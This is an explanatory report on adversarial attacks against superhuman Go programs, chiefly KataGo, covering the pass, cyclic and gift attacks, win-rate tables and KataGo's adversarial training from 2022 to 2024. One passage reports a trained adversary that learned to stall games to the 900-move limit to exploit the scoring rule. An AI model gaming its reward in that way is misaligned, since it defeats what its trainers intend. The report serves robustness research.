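# Adversarial training as a defence for game-playing AI, and the limits of its protection

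## How Go programs learn, how they are attacked, and what adversarial training does

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning system more reliable. Developers search for inputs or opponents that make the system fail, then train it on those cases until it no longer fails on them. The method is best known from image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories, where a change too faint for a person to notice can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Researchers have since tried it on language models and on programs that play games.

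Among games, adversarial training has been tested most fully in Go. KataGo, the open-source program that Wu (2019) introduced in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, plays far above the level of any human professional. Yet in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained opponents that beat KataGo in more than 97% of games, even though these opponents lost to human amateurs. KataGo's developer and researchers at FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute, then separately tried to remove the weakness with adversarial training.

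*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons why Go should be an easy place to make an AI robust. KataGo starts from a higher level of skill, relative to humans, than image classifiers or language models do. An attacker can only make legal moves. Go is also zero-sum (one side's gain is the other's loss), so a perfect player would do well against every opponent, and nothing in the game itself forces a designer to trade strength for robustness. A network of limited size may still have to give up some ordinary strength, and Tseng and colleagues were willing to accept that for their own defence.

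### The rules of Go

KataGo trained on variants of the rules that Tromp and Taylor (2014) set out in *The game of Go*. Two players, Black and White, take turns either placing a stone on an empty point of a 19 by 19 grid or passing. Stones of one colour that touch along the grid lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A group with no liberties is removed from the board, so a player captures an enemy group by filling its last liberty. The game ends when both players pass in succession. Players then score one point for each of their stones on the board and each empty point that only their stones border. White usually receives a few extra points to offset Black's first move, often 7.5, where the half point prevents ties.

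In some positions, the two players could capture single stones back and forth forever, repeating the same board arrangements. Tromp and Taylor therefore forbid any move that recreates an earlier arrangement of the whole board, a rule called positional superko. (A variant, situational superko, forbids the repetition only when the same player is to move.) A player who wants to recapture must first play somewhere else, and the opponent may use the pause to settle the position. So whether a capture is legal can depend on earlier positions as well as the current one.

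Much of the skill in Go lies in judging which groups will survive. A group is alive if its owner can prevent its capture whatever the opponent does, and dead if its owner cannot. Many groups are neither, and their fate depends on who moves first. The usual way to live is to enclose two separate empty spaces, called eyes. An enemy stone placed in a one-point eye has no liberties, so it can capture the group only if that eye was the group's last liberty, and a group with two eyes always has another. KataGo's rulebook defines a stricter form of life, the pass-alive group, which the opponent cannot capture even if the owner never replies. Players seldom need that much security, and most living groups survive because their owner would recognise a threat and answer it in time.

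A cyclic group is a set of connected stones that forms a closed ring around other stones. The website *Adversarial policies in Go* describes the attack that made these groups notorious. The attacker lays down a small group, the victim surrounds it, and the attacker then surrounds the victim's ring. The victim can save the ring by capturing the stones in the middle, which gives it more room. Otherwise the ring may run out of liberties before those stones do, and its loss decides the game. Human amateurs easily find the right move, but KataGo typically rates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. A strategy that steers the program into this error is called a cyclic attack.

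### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The network receives the position, some of the preceding moves and hand-built features, and produces several outputs, called heads. The policy head gives a probability for each possible next move, and the value head estimates the chance of winning from the current position. Other heads, used only in training, predict the final score and which player will end up owning each point. Wu added them because a win or loss alone gives the network little information about where it went wrong, whereas an ownership prediction ties the error to a particular region of the board.

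The search builds a tree of continuations, one position at a time. Each step starts from the position on the board and walks down the tree, at every node taking the move $m$ with the highest value of

$$V(m) + k\,P(m)\,\frac{\sqrt{T}}{1+n_m}$$

Here $V(m)$ is the average evaluation of the positions examined so far beneath $m$, $P(m)$ is the probability that the policy head assigned to $m$, and $n_m$ is the number of times the search has already chosen $m$. $T$ is the sum of these counts over all the moves available at the node, and $k$ is a constant, 1.1 in Wu's main run. The left-hand term favours moves that have turned out well. The right-hand term favours moves that the network rates as probable and the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as $n_m$ grows. When the search reaches a position outside the tree, the program adds the position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates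 the averages above it.

Each of these steps is a visit, and how much a program searches is usually measured in visits per move. When the budget runs out, KataGo chooses a move, strongly favouring the one with the most visits. Tseng and colleagues place the threshold of superhuman play at 64 visits, and many experiments use 4,096. Wang and colleagues went up to ten million in one test, which takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

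Search corrects many of the network's mistakes, because a continuation that ends badly lowers the average value of every move leading to it. But $V$ and $P$ come from the same network. If the value head rates a doomed group as safe, nearly every position before the actual capture gets a favourable value, and the average doesn't fall until the search reaches the capture. The policy head can delay that further. Wu notes that when all moves look equally good, each move's share of visits is roughly proportional to $P$, so a saving move with a probability of one in a thousand gets about one visit in a thousand until something in its own subtree makes it look better.

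### What self-play rewards

KataGo learned without human games. It began with random moves, played against itself, and trained on the record, a procedure known as self-play. Leaving aside the extra heads, the network learns by reducing the quantity

$$L = -a\log w\;-\;\sum_{m} s(m)\log P(m)\;+\;b\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

In the first term, $w$ is the probability that the value head gave to the game's actual result, win or loss. In the second, $s(m)$ comes from the share of visits that the search gave to move $m$, and $P(m)$ is again the policy head's probability for that move. The last term keeps the network's weights $\theta$ small, and $a$ and $b$ are constants. The policy head thus learns to propose, without searching, the moves that the search favoured. A better network improves the search, which then supplies better targets for the next network. Wu's main run produced 4.2 million games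 in 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors.

Every part of this loop rewards good results against an opponent much like the learner, including the promotion test. In the 2019 run, a new network replaced the current one if it won at least 100 of 200 games between them.

A little arithmetic shows what such training can overlook. Suppose that a certain kind of position makes up a fraction $q$ of the training data. The average loss is

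$$(1-q)\,L_{\text{common}} + q\,L_{\text{rare}}$$

With $q = 0.001$, the network can be badly wrong about the rare positions and barely raise the average. This average measures average-case performance, which is how well a system does in the situations it ordinarily meets. Worst-case performance is how well it does against the most damaging input or opponent allowed. An opponent who knows how to steer the game into the rare position raises $q$ from 0.001 to nearly 1, and the same network starts to lose most of its games.

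Rarity aside, self-play can also reinforce the network's mistakes. Suppose the network wrongly rates a ring of stones as safe. The copy it plays against makes the same mistake, so it has no reason to attack the ring. The ring survives, and the value head trains on a result that agrees with the mistake. Wu built in some protection by having the program mix three parts of the policy head's probabilities with one part random noise at the start of each full search, so that it sometimes tries moves it would otherwise ignore. This helps it find a single good move, but probably helps much less with a plan that works only after a long run of odd moves. Tseng and colleagues suspect a similar effect, in which an opponent with identical strength and reasoning may discourage exploration and leave the learner stuck with a method of judging groups that fails on rings. They consider this the most likely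 remaining explanation but do not claim to have proved it.

Self-play as used in practice has not been proved to protect a program against worst-case opponents. Before these results, there was reason to expect that it would, because each player is always trying to beat the other. Mathematicians have proved that idealised versions of self-play converge to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching, and in a zero-sum game no opponent can exploit an equilibrium strategy. But in rock-paper-scissors, a learner that trains only against its latest self can cycle through the three choices, since each new choice beats the last and loses to the one before it. Czarnecki and colleagues argued in 2020 that real games such as Go have fewer of these cycles as skill rises. Wang and colleagues still found one near the top level of play, in which their adversary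 beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary.

### Adversaries and threat models

An adversarial example is an input built to make a model err, often by making a small change to an ordinary input. In the standard version for images, the attacker may change every pixel by up to a small fixed amount. Lan and colleagues applied the idea to Go in 2022. They found that adding two well-chosen moves to a board made KataGo play badly when it used fewer than 50 visits. Wang and colleagues object that this gives the attacker an unrealistic power, because someone who can force a move on the opponent has easier ways to win, such as making the opponent resign.

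Their own attack uses an adversarial policy, a way of playing trained to make one particular opponent fail. The adversary (the attacking system) can only place stones or pass, like any other player, and the victim (the system under attack) loses by its own errors. To distinguish this from building a stronger Go program, Wang and colleagues look for the circle just described. If the victim beats a third player who beats the adversary, the adversary must be exploiting a specific weakness. They also track how much training the adversary receives, because a rival program trained for longer than KataGo would win games too, and researchers would learn nothing about KataGo's weaknesses from those wins.

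A threat model specifies what an attacker may know and do. With white-box access, the attacker has the victim's weights, the numbers that define its network. With black-box access, the attacker can at most play against the victim and watch the results. The Go experiments mostly grant grey-box access: the attacker may run the victim's network on any position and read its outputs, but cannot see the weights or use the network's internals to compute how changing the input would change the outputs. Somebody with a running copy of a commercial program has roughly this access. For an open-source program like KataGo, grey-box access if anything understates what an attacker could have.

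Grey-box access allows a training method called victim-play. The adversary repeatedly plays against a frozen copy of the victim and trains only on its own moves, because the aim is to exploit the victim, not imitate it. When the adversary searches ahead, it takes the victim's replies from the victim's own network, whereas an ordinary program assumes that its opponent will play as it would. The threat model also assumes that the victim does not change during the attack, which suits a program that its owners have released and no longer update. A victim that kept learning during the attack might be harder to exploit.

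The results of testing a defence depend heavily on when the attack was made. A fixed attack stays the same after developers build the defence, while an adaptive attack is retrained or redesigned against the finished defence. Developers can prepare for an attack they have already seen, so success against it may reflect either a general improvement or preparation for that attack alone. An adaptive attack is a more informative test because attackers outside the laboratory can normally change their methods after the defence is finished.

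### Exploitability

Game theory has an exact measure of worst-case weakness. For a policy $\pi$ in a two-player zero-sum game, exploitability is

$$\text{expl}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'}\,u(\pi',\pi)\;-\;v^{*}$$

where $u(\pi',\pi)$ is the expected payoff to an opponent who plays $\pi'$, and $v^{*}$ is the minimax value, the opponent's payoff when both sides play perfectly. A policy with exploitability zero gives its opponents nothing beyond what perfect play would have earned them anyway. In Go, count a win as 1 and a loss as 0, draw lots for the colours and rule out ties. The game is then symmetrical and $v^{*}$ equals one half. An adversary that wins 90% of its games proves that the victim's exploitability is at least 0.4.

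Exploitability is a maximum over every possible way of playing, and a trained adversary is only one of those ways. A successful adversary therefore gives a lower bound on exploitability, while an unsuccessful one shows only that this attempt, with the resources it used, did not work. Researchers can compute exploitability exactly for some small games, but not for Go, which has about $10^{172}$ possible positions.

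In a game like Go, where both players see everything and chance plays no part, a program that always answers the same game with the same moves has an exploitability of either zero or the full one half when it plays the colour that wins under perfect play. If some line of play beats it, an opponent who knows that line can repeat it in every game, so its exploitability is one half. It is zero only if no such line exists. KataGo's search includes some randomness, so this division does not apply to it exactly, but perfect play in Go is out of reach, and Wang and colleagues take it for granted that the program has weak spots. Sturdy and fragile programs therefore differ in practice by how hard their weak spots are to find and how gross the errors are.

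### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training makes a classifier's average error small. Adversarial training tries to make the average error small after an attacker has done his worst to each input:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The classifier $f_\theta$ has weights $\theta$, and $(x,y)$ is an input and its correct label, drawn from the data $D$. The set $\Delta$ contains the changes $\delta$ that the threat model allows, such as all pixel changes below a certain size. The loss $L$ is large when the classifier is wrong. Removing the inner maximum and setting $\delta$ to zero gives ordinary training.

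The counterpart for a game is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\pi'\in\Pi}\;u(\pi',\pi_\theta)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the victim's policy and $\Pi$ is the set of opponents under consideration. There is no longer an average over a stock of data, because the opponent's moves help to decide which positions arise. If $\Pi$ contains every possible opponent, this problem is the same as minimising exploitability, since the two expressions differ only by the constant $v^{*}$.

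Nobody can solve the inner maximum for systems of any size. For an image classifier the loss has a great many peaks as $\delta$ varies, so the trainer starts somewhere, takes a number of steps uphill, and uses whatever alteration the steps arrive at. For Go the trainer runs victim-play for as long as the budget lasts and uses the adversary that comes out. Write $A(\theta)$ for the attack found in this way. Then

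$$u\big(A(\theta),\pi_\theta\big)\;\le\;\max_{\pi'\in\Pi}u(\pi',\pi_\theta)$$

Training lowers the left-hand side, but does not guarantee that the right-hand side also falls. A victim that loses many games by misjudging rings could learn to count their liberties correctly, and then every attack of that family would fail. Or it could learn to recognise only the few shapes of ring that this adversary builds, which would defeat this adversary but leave other shapes as dangerous as before. The victim's results against $A(\theta)$ would look the same in both cases. An adaptive attack can distinguish them if it succeeds, but if it fails, a better attack might still have succeeded.

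Researchers have tried two kinds of adversarial training on KataGo, which replace the maximum in the formula in different ways. In positional adversarial training, the program starts some of its self-play games from positions taken from known attacks, and these positions stand in for the worst opponent. In iterated adversarial training, the trainers train an adversary against the victim, train the victim against that adversary, and repeat. This is closer to the formula because each round searches for a new weakness in the current victim. However, it takes a lot of computation, and the attack found in each round may not be the strongest possible.

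### Three measures of robustness

An image classifier is robust if its label for an image does not change when the image is altered within a set limit. Go has no natural equivalent, and exploitability is impossible to compute and too coarse a measure. Tseng and colleagues therefore propose three new measures.

Human robustness concerns the kind of mistake a system makes. A system has it in a given environment if an all-knowing observer could never get a substantially better result by handing some of the system's decisions to a person of ordinary skill. The observer chooses the moment, so the person need not guess when the system is about to go wrong. The person decides without hindsight and has to improve the outcome consistently and on purpose, which excludes lucky guesses. A Go program fails this test if an amateur who took over could save the ring by capturing the stones inside it. The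 environment has to be specified because one can always invent a perverse setting in which no program would pass, such as an opponent that resigns at the first sign of human help.

Training-compute robustness concerns the price of an attack. Fix the amount of computation that each side may use per move. The robustness of a policy at level $p$ is then the smallest amount of computation that suffices to train an adversary which wins at least a fraction $1-p$ of the games. The usual unit is the GPU-day, one day of work by one graphics processor, here an Nvidia V100. At the 50% level the figure can never exceed what the victim itself cost to train, because a second copy of the victim would win half the games. With white-box access it drops to zero, since the attacker can just copy the weights. Experiments can only ever show that an attack costs this much or less, as somebody may find a cheaper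 method later. The first cyclic adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, about a tenth of the 21,681 that Tseng and colleagues estimate for the KataGo network it beat. (Wang and colleagues, who had a lower estimate of KataGo's cost, put the share at 14%.)

Tseng and colleagues describe inference-compute robustness as a more speculative kind. It concerns whether a program can correct its own mistakes when it has more time to search, and they define it as the rate at which the program's win rate against an adversary rises with more search. For comparison, they match the program against a copy of itself with a fixed search budget. If extra visits help much less against the adversary than against the copy, the program lacks this kind of robustness. The undefended KataGo did poorly, because raising its search from 4,096 visits to ten million lowered the adversary's win rate only from 97% to 72%.

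A program can do well on one of these measures and badly on the others. Tseng and colleagues trained some adversaries that took little compute to train and relied on blunders no human would make. The defended programs recovered quickly against several of these adversaries once they had more visits.

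## Experiment: weak opponents that beat an undefended Go program

In 2022 and 2023 Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo before anyone had trained it to resist deliberate exploitation. Their main target was the strongest KataGo network with a reliable rating at the time, and they found two ways to beat it. The pass attack exploited the way a game of Go ends, and a short piece of code stopped it. The cyclic attack exploited how KataGo evaluated ring-shaped groups, and it kept working when KataGo searched far more than in normal use.

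### Training the adversary

The adversary's network is much smaller than its victim's, with 6 blocks of layers instead of 40. It started from random weights, partly because grey-box access rules out copying KataGo's weights and partly because a copy might simply have become a better Go player. It learned by victim-play against frozen KataGo networks. At first it lost almost every game, but it could still learn from the losses because it has the same extra heads as KataGo, which are trained on more than the game's result.

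When the adversary searches ahead, it samples the victim's replies from the victim's policy head. If it used its own network for these replies, the simulated victim would defend groups that the real victim leaves undefended. On its own turns, the adversary uses the same kind of formula as KataGo, but excludes from the averages and counts any position where the victim is to move, unless the game ends there.

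This takes about one network evaluation per simulated reply, but the adversary plans against a victim that never searches. A recursive version runs the victim's whole search at each of its simulated turns, which multiplies the computation by the number of visits in that search. With 600 visits for the adversary and 4,096 for the victim, that could mean about 2.5 million evaluations per move. Wang and colleagues trained with the simpler version and used the recursive one only in a few tests.

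An adversary that has just begun training learns little from losing to a superhuman opponent, so the researchers also used a curriculum, a sequence of victims of rising strength. They could do this because KataGo's developers publish networks from its whole training history. The adversary that found the cyclic attack started against an early network no larger than itself and moved on each time it won more than half its games. After it had passed eleven networks, all playing without search, it played the last one again, now searching with 2 visits per move, then 4, then 8, and eventually 131,072. At this stage it had to win 75% of its games to advance.

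The adversary played about a million games, fewer than 2% of the number used to train KataGo. These games still took 2,223 GPU-days, 14% of what Wang and colleagues estimate for KataGo's training, because the later games needed more computation for the victim's long searches.

### The pass attack and its patch

The pass attack took far less compute, at 20 GPU-days, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. The adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, which plays at about the level of a top-100 European player. The adversary secured one corner, let KataGo surround the rest of the board, and scattered a few weak stones there. When the adversary then passed, KataGo's evaluation put it far ahead and it passed too, which ended the game.

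Two human players would have agreed that the scattered stones were dead, removed them and given KataGo the win. The experiment used KataGo's training rules, which remove such stones automatically only where the surrounding groups are pass-alive, meaning they cannot be captured even if their owner always passes. KataGo's groups were not, so the stones stayed on the board. An empty region that touches both colours scores for neither player, so KataGo got nothing for the large space around the stones, while the adversary got its whole corner. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times, and it won the three games in which it played on. After its last move it predicted, on average, a win by 134.5 points, when one more pass would make it lose by 86.

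The attack first appeared in a 2022 workshop paper, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*. Some Go players objected that the adversary had won on a technicality. In a LessWrong discussion, *adversarial policies beat professional level go ais*, they argued that KataGo's developers had built it for human users and that it would have won under the rules people use. One of the paper's authors replied that KataGo's network receives the rules as an input and had trained on the ones used in the experiment. KataGo would not have won the sample games under any of the area-scoring rules it supports. Wang and colleagues had also switched off the optional settings that make KataGo pass earlier for the convenience of human opponents.

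So KataGo did lose under rules it had trained on. However, a commenter in the same discussion pointed out that a little search fixes the problem, since the program only has to examine what happens if both sides pass. He reported that KataGo's developer was untroubled for this reason, among others. Later measurements support the point about search. In the workshop paper's abstract, the researchers claimed a win rate above 50% against KataGo with enough search to be nearly superhuman. When they repeated the tests with settings closer to real matches, the adversary won 88% of games against KataGo with 8 visits, and only when it used the recursive search. It won 8% against 16 visits and could not exploit the program at 32 or more.

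According to *Pass attack*, a page on the project's website, the researchers wrote the patch so that later adversaries would not get stuck on the same trick. It prevents KataGo from passing while it has a legal move outside its own pass-alive territory, and from playing inside that territory, where it might fill in its own liberties. The pass-adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. The patch weakened KataGo only slightly, as the patched version won about 46% of its games against the original.

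The patch created a new weakness. In a situation called seki, opposing groups share their last liberties, and whoever plays there first loses stones. The right move is then to pass, which the patch usually forbids. The researchers trained another adversary, starting from the weights of an early KataGo network, and it learned to set up such positions. It consistently beat the patched program but lost to the unpatched one.

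### The cyclic attack, move by move

The cyclic attack developed slowly during training against the patched KataGo. At around 220 million training steps, the adversary won by luring the victim into forming large groups with few liberties. This worked against KataGo without search, but almost never when KataGo used 4,096 visits of search. From about 270 million steps, the adversary mostly attacked rings of stones. It began to beat victims that used a lot of search consistently only near 500 million steps. By then, its traps left more moves between the victim's decisive mistake and the capture, so the victim had to search further ahead to see the capture coming.

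An expert player on the team annotated a typical game, in which the adversary played White against the patched KataGo with 1,600 visits. White's opening moves were poor, and before move 10 KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90%. A strong human playing Black would also have had a large advantage.

At move 20 White started to build a square of four stones in one quarter of the board, a group that players would normally consider dead. Elsewhere it stayed near the edges and let Black take the centre. The analyst suspects this helped later, because Black was already so strong in the centre that it could ignore several White moves there.

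White began using the written-off stones at move 74. Over more than a hundred moves, it surrounded Black's stones in the top left and led Black to form a group that looped around and connected to itself. In games like this, KataGo typically gives itself a better than 99% chance of winning for most of the game, and its estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

Until White's move 189, Black could have saved the ring with a straightforward move and won by a huge margin. The analyst judged that even someone who had played for only a few months might have found that move. Black played elsewhere, and after move 189 nothing could save the ring. The game went on for another 109 moves, but Black could not recover.

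The patch against the pass attack worked because the program lost those games through one kind of move, a pass made too early. Here, almost any move that fails to save the ring could lose the game. A rule against the error would have to judge correctly when a group is in danger, which is much of what the network is for. KataGo's network misjudges rings even though it receives hand-coded information about liberties. KataGo's developer later tried to remove the weakness by training on such positions.

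Playing strangely isn't enough alone to produce these wins. Wang and colleagues wrote several crude opponents by hand, including one that plays random moves as near the edge as it can. Playing White, it won 45% of its games against the unpatched KataGo running without search. None of the crude opponents did well against the patched version.

### Results against more search

The finished adversary used 600 visits per move against victims that used anything from none to ten million. Wang and colleagues report these results:

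| Victim's visits per move | KataGo version | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Unpatched | 1,000 | 100% |
| No search | Patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Unpatched | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 4,096 | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | Unpatched | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | Unpatched | 50 | 72% |

The unpatched results rule out the patch as the cause of the losses. Giving the adversary more than 600 visits did not help it further, so it was probably not winning by looking further ahead. It tends to win or lose by a lot because it gives away most of the board while trying to capture a large group. *Cyclic attack*, another page on the project's website, shows ten games against the patched KataGo with 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight, seven of them by more than 100 points, and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5 points.

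The adversary could beat KataGo at 4,096 visits before it finished training. An earlier version trained for 750 GPU-days won about 65% of its games against the patched program, and one trained for 1,206 GPU-days won 94%.

The results at the largest search budgets are less certain. With 50 games, a 72% win rate has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 58% to 84%, so the gap between one million and ten million visits could be due to chance. The ten-million-visit victim also ran 1,024 search threads in parallel to finish in a reasonable time, and parallel search tends to weaken a program for a given number of visits. Search clearly helps KataGo, but the adversary still won most of its games at these budgets.

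The maximum exploitability is 0.5, and the 97.3% win rate gives a lower bound of about 0.47 for KataGo at 4,096 visits. At ten million visits, the lower bound is 0.22, or 0.08 using the bottom of the confidence interval.

These win rates don't show how many other weaknesses KataGo has. Victim-play rewards an adversary for winning, so once it has a reliable attack, it gains little reward from finding another. The cyclic attack appeared only after the patch had made the pass attack useless, and it may have kept the adversary from finding other attacks.

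The victim's wins are poor evidence that it detected the danger. The analyst studied ten games that the adversary lost, and in all of them the adversary had produced a ring or a ring with one stone missing. In four, the adversary could have captured the ring at once or on its next turn with correct play, but let the victim escape. Some of these mistakes occurred because the adversary's search assumed a victim without search, and so did not prioritise capturing quickly. In the other six, the victim broke out, but mostly with moves that a player far ahead might make anyway to tidy up the game.

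### Amateurs, other programs and a human attacker

The adversary is weak against people. One of the researchers, a novice at Go, beat it by 36.5 points as Black and by 65.5 as White. The team also opened it to the public for a month on KGS, an online Go server, where it played more than 2,300 games and ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's grade. It was at some disadvantage there because its search still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies. Wang and colleagues doubt that an accurate model of its human opponents would have helped much, since the adversary adapts poorly even to other versions of KataGo.

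They also played it against two other superhuman programs, with no further training. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) argue in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* that this is a significant weakness, because the best human players would struggle to win even 1% of such games.

The low percentages reflect the adversary's narrow training more than the safety of the other programs, because a human using the same strategy did far better. Kellin Pelrine, a team member described by the Financial Times as one level below the top amateur rank, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. On KGS he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team and the strongest program available there at the time.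 He then gave it head starts of 3, 5 and finally 9 stones and won each time, although a professional with a nine-stone head start would be almost certain to beat any opponent.

Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move. In the KataGo game, he had his inner group in place by move 36. By move 95, he had made completing the ring the best move for KataGo, which was playing Black, so it could help set up its own capture while playing well. He had surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210, when it could no longer save the stones there. He also had to hold enough of the board elsewhere throughout the game for the capture to decide the result.

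He had no access to the weights or policy head outputs of the programs he beat, and he had not played the many games against them that victim-play requires. An attacker could therefore develop a strategy against an open-source program and use it on a closed one. Other players have since used the cyclic attack to beat several more programs, including Sai and Fine Art.

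## Observation: KataGo's own training against the attack since 2022

KataGo's main training run was still going when Wang and colleagues found the cyclic attack. Volunteers generate its self-play games on their own computers and anyone can download the networks, so outsiders could follow the training. In December 2022 David Wu, KataGo's developer, began training the program on positions from the attack. Researchers then attacked three of the resulting networks, from May 2023, December 2023 and May 2024. The networks learned to beat the attacks covered in their training, but new adversaries kept beating them.

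### Starting self-play inside the attack

Wu used positional adversarial training, in which some self-play games start from a position where the cyclic attack is already in progress, and KataGo then plays both sides as usual. According to Tseng and colleagues, 0.08% of self-play games at first began from hand-written positions modelled on the original adversary's play. When people playing online found other arrangements of rings that fooled KataGo, Wu added positions of this kind too, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

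He had used seeded games before. About 14% of KataGo's self-play games start from custom positions that ordinary self-play rarely reaches. Some of these positions come from the Flying Dagger, a notoriously difficult opening sequence that early versions of KataGo misplayed until its training included such positions.

Seeding probably helps because it makes both copies of the network play out positions that they misjudge in the same way. If the game begins with the ring already close to capture, the search has a good chance of finding the capture within a few moves, and the value head then trains on a result that contradicts its estimate. The method needs no adversary during training and uses games efficiently. But someone who knows Go has to choose the positions, and the network trains mainly on the kinds of ring that person thought to include.

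According to Tseng and colleagues, one reason the share stayed so small is that Wu was less willing than they were to give up average playing strength. That is understandable, since people mostly use KataGo to study ordinary games, where few opponents build rings on purpose.

Even a small share of KataGo's training games amounts to many games. KataGo's training data grew by about 1.26 billion rows, each recording one position, between the last network before adversarial training and the May 2024 network. The statistics on KataGo's training site work out at about 49 rows per game, so this was roughly 25 million games. About 20,000 of them would have started from attack positions if the share was 0.08%, and about 75,000 if it was 0.3%.

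### The May 2023 network

KataGo's adversarial training took several hundred million steps to sharply reduce the original adversary's win rate. By May 2023, the program had trained on attack positions for five months. Playing without search, it beat the original adversary in 1,882 of 2,000 games (94.1%), according to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the attack project's website. The undefended network had lost every game under the same conditions.

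Wang and colleagues then retrained their adversary against the new network for another 168 million steps, which took about 1,155 GPU-days. The retrained adversary won 188 of 400 games (47%) when KataGo used 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 (17.5%) when KataGo used 100,000. The second result comes from only 40 games, so the true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 33%. The adversary still won by capturing rings, but it now built them around the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

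A win rate below 50% can expose a failure of human robustness. It doesn't prove that a program is exploitable in the game-theoretic sense, because perfect play would win half the games anyway. The retrained adversary was winning nearly half its games against a superhuman program with much the same trick as before, which amateurs can counter.

### Two attacks on the December 2023 network

By December 2023 KataGo had received 3.3 times as much adversarial training data as the May network. It had also moved to a new network design with 18 blocks of layers, which played better for the same amount of computation. At 64 visits its estimated rating was higher than any human player has reached. The original adversary could no longer beat it at all, so Tseng and colleagues trained two new ones.

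They called one of these the continuous adversary because it kept up with changes to KataGo. They started from the adversary that Wang and colleagues had retrained against the May network, and over several months they replaced its opponent with newer KataGo networks, the last released on 11 December. After 1,098 more GPU-days of training, it won 65% of its games against the December network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. The network in this test was slightly newer than any it had trained against, so the attack still worked after at least one further round of updates to KataGo.

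The continuous adversary built almost the same shape inside the ring in every game, while the original adversary had varied it. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's training had eliminated many of the attacks that used to work, and that an adversary now had to be more precise to succeed.

The researchers also looked for weaknesses in KataGo unrelated to rings. They took an early version of the original adversary, saved before it discovered the cyclic attack, and trained it against the December network, starting at 4 visits and working up to 512. For a time it learned to stall, using repeated captures to drag games out to the 900-move limit, at which point the training software scored the board as it stood. The researchers first counted these games as losses, which cut their share from 59% to 22%, and then as worse than any ordinary loss, which stopped the stalling.

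The resulting gift adversary won 91% of its games against the December network at 512 visits. Training it, including the early version it started from, took about 1,860 GPU-days, or 6% of the compute used to train the December network.

### How the gift attack works

The attack gets KataGo to hand over two stones for nothing, in a way that brings one of the adversary's dead groups back to life. In its simplest form it needs three points in a row beside that group. A KataGo stone stands on the middle point, and the points on either side are empty. The exchange then goes as follows:

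1. KataGo adds a stone on one of the outer points. It now has a pair of stones, and their last liberty is the other outer point.
2. The adversary plays on that liberty and captures both stones. Its own new stone has only one liberty, the middle point.
3. KataGo would like to play on the middle point and capture that stone. This would recreate the board as it stood before the gift, with one KataGo stone between two empty points, and positional superko forbids it.
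4. KataGo has to play somewhere else first. The adversary uses its next turn to fill the middle point, which turns the remaining space into an eye.

If the group already has one eye, it is now alive. KataGo could have prevented this at the start by playing on the other outer point, which connects its stone to safety. It could also make a threat elsewhere that the adversary has to answer, and then recapture legally. The attack therefore works best when KataGo has few such threats.

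*Positional adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, follows one such game at 512 visits. KataGo took an early lead and by move 24 estimated its chance of winning at 98%. The adversary later pushed into KataGo's territory, notably at moves 117 and 127, with stones that correct play would have captured. At move 206 KataGo first offered two stones for capture. This did no harm yet, and KataGo kept making such offers in two parts of the board. After move 263 the adversary had an eye at the top, so another such offer there would save its whole group. KataGo made that offer at move 344, lost the two stones at move 345 and could not recapture. The adversary had its second eye by move 347. The same thing happened on the left side at move 366, and the adversary won by 10.5 points.

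KataGo had the information to avoid this, because it trained under superko rules and its network receives an input that marks the moves superko makes illegal. The gift would gain it nothing even without the rule, and an amateur would not offer the stones.

More search helps a great deal against the gift adversary, because the damage follows within a few moves of the gift. The adversary's win rate drops sharply above 1,024 visits. The threat in a cyclic attack can stay hidden for much longer.

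The evidence suggests that training against rings did not create this new weakness. After the researchers told Wu about the attack, he examined older KataGo networks and found that they misjudged the same positions. But the gift adversary couldn't win a single game against the undefended 2022 network, even when that network used only 4 visits. Wu attributes this to the adversary having specialised in steering the December 2023 network into these positions.

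### The February 2024 update and the big adversary

In February 2024 Wu added positions from the continuous and gift adversaries to KataGo's training. By May, the continuous adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary, which had won 91% of games at 512 visits, lost all 200 games. KataGo improved faster against the continuous adversary than it first had against the original attack.

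Tseng and colleagues then attacked the May 2024 network, again starting from the adversary produced by the May 2023 retraining. The new version, which they named the big adversary, built a larger, oblong ring. It won 75% of its games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536, about a thousand times the search KataGo needs for superhuman play.

| KataGo network | Adversary | Victim's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
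|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Original | No search | 5.9% |
| May 2023 | Original, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | Original, retrained | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023 | Continuous | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Continuous | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023 | Big | 65,536 | 35% |
| May 2024 | Gift | 512 | 0% |
| May 2024 | Continuous | 4,096 | 3% |
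| May 2024 | Big | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | Big | 65,536 | 56% |

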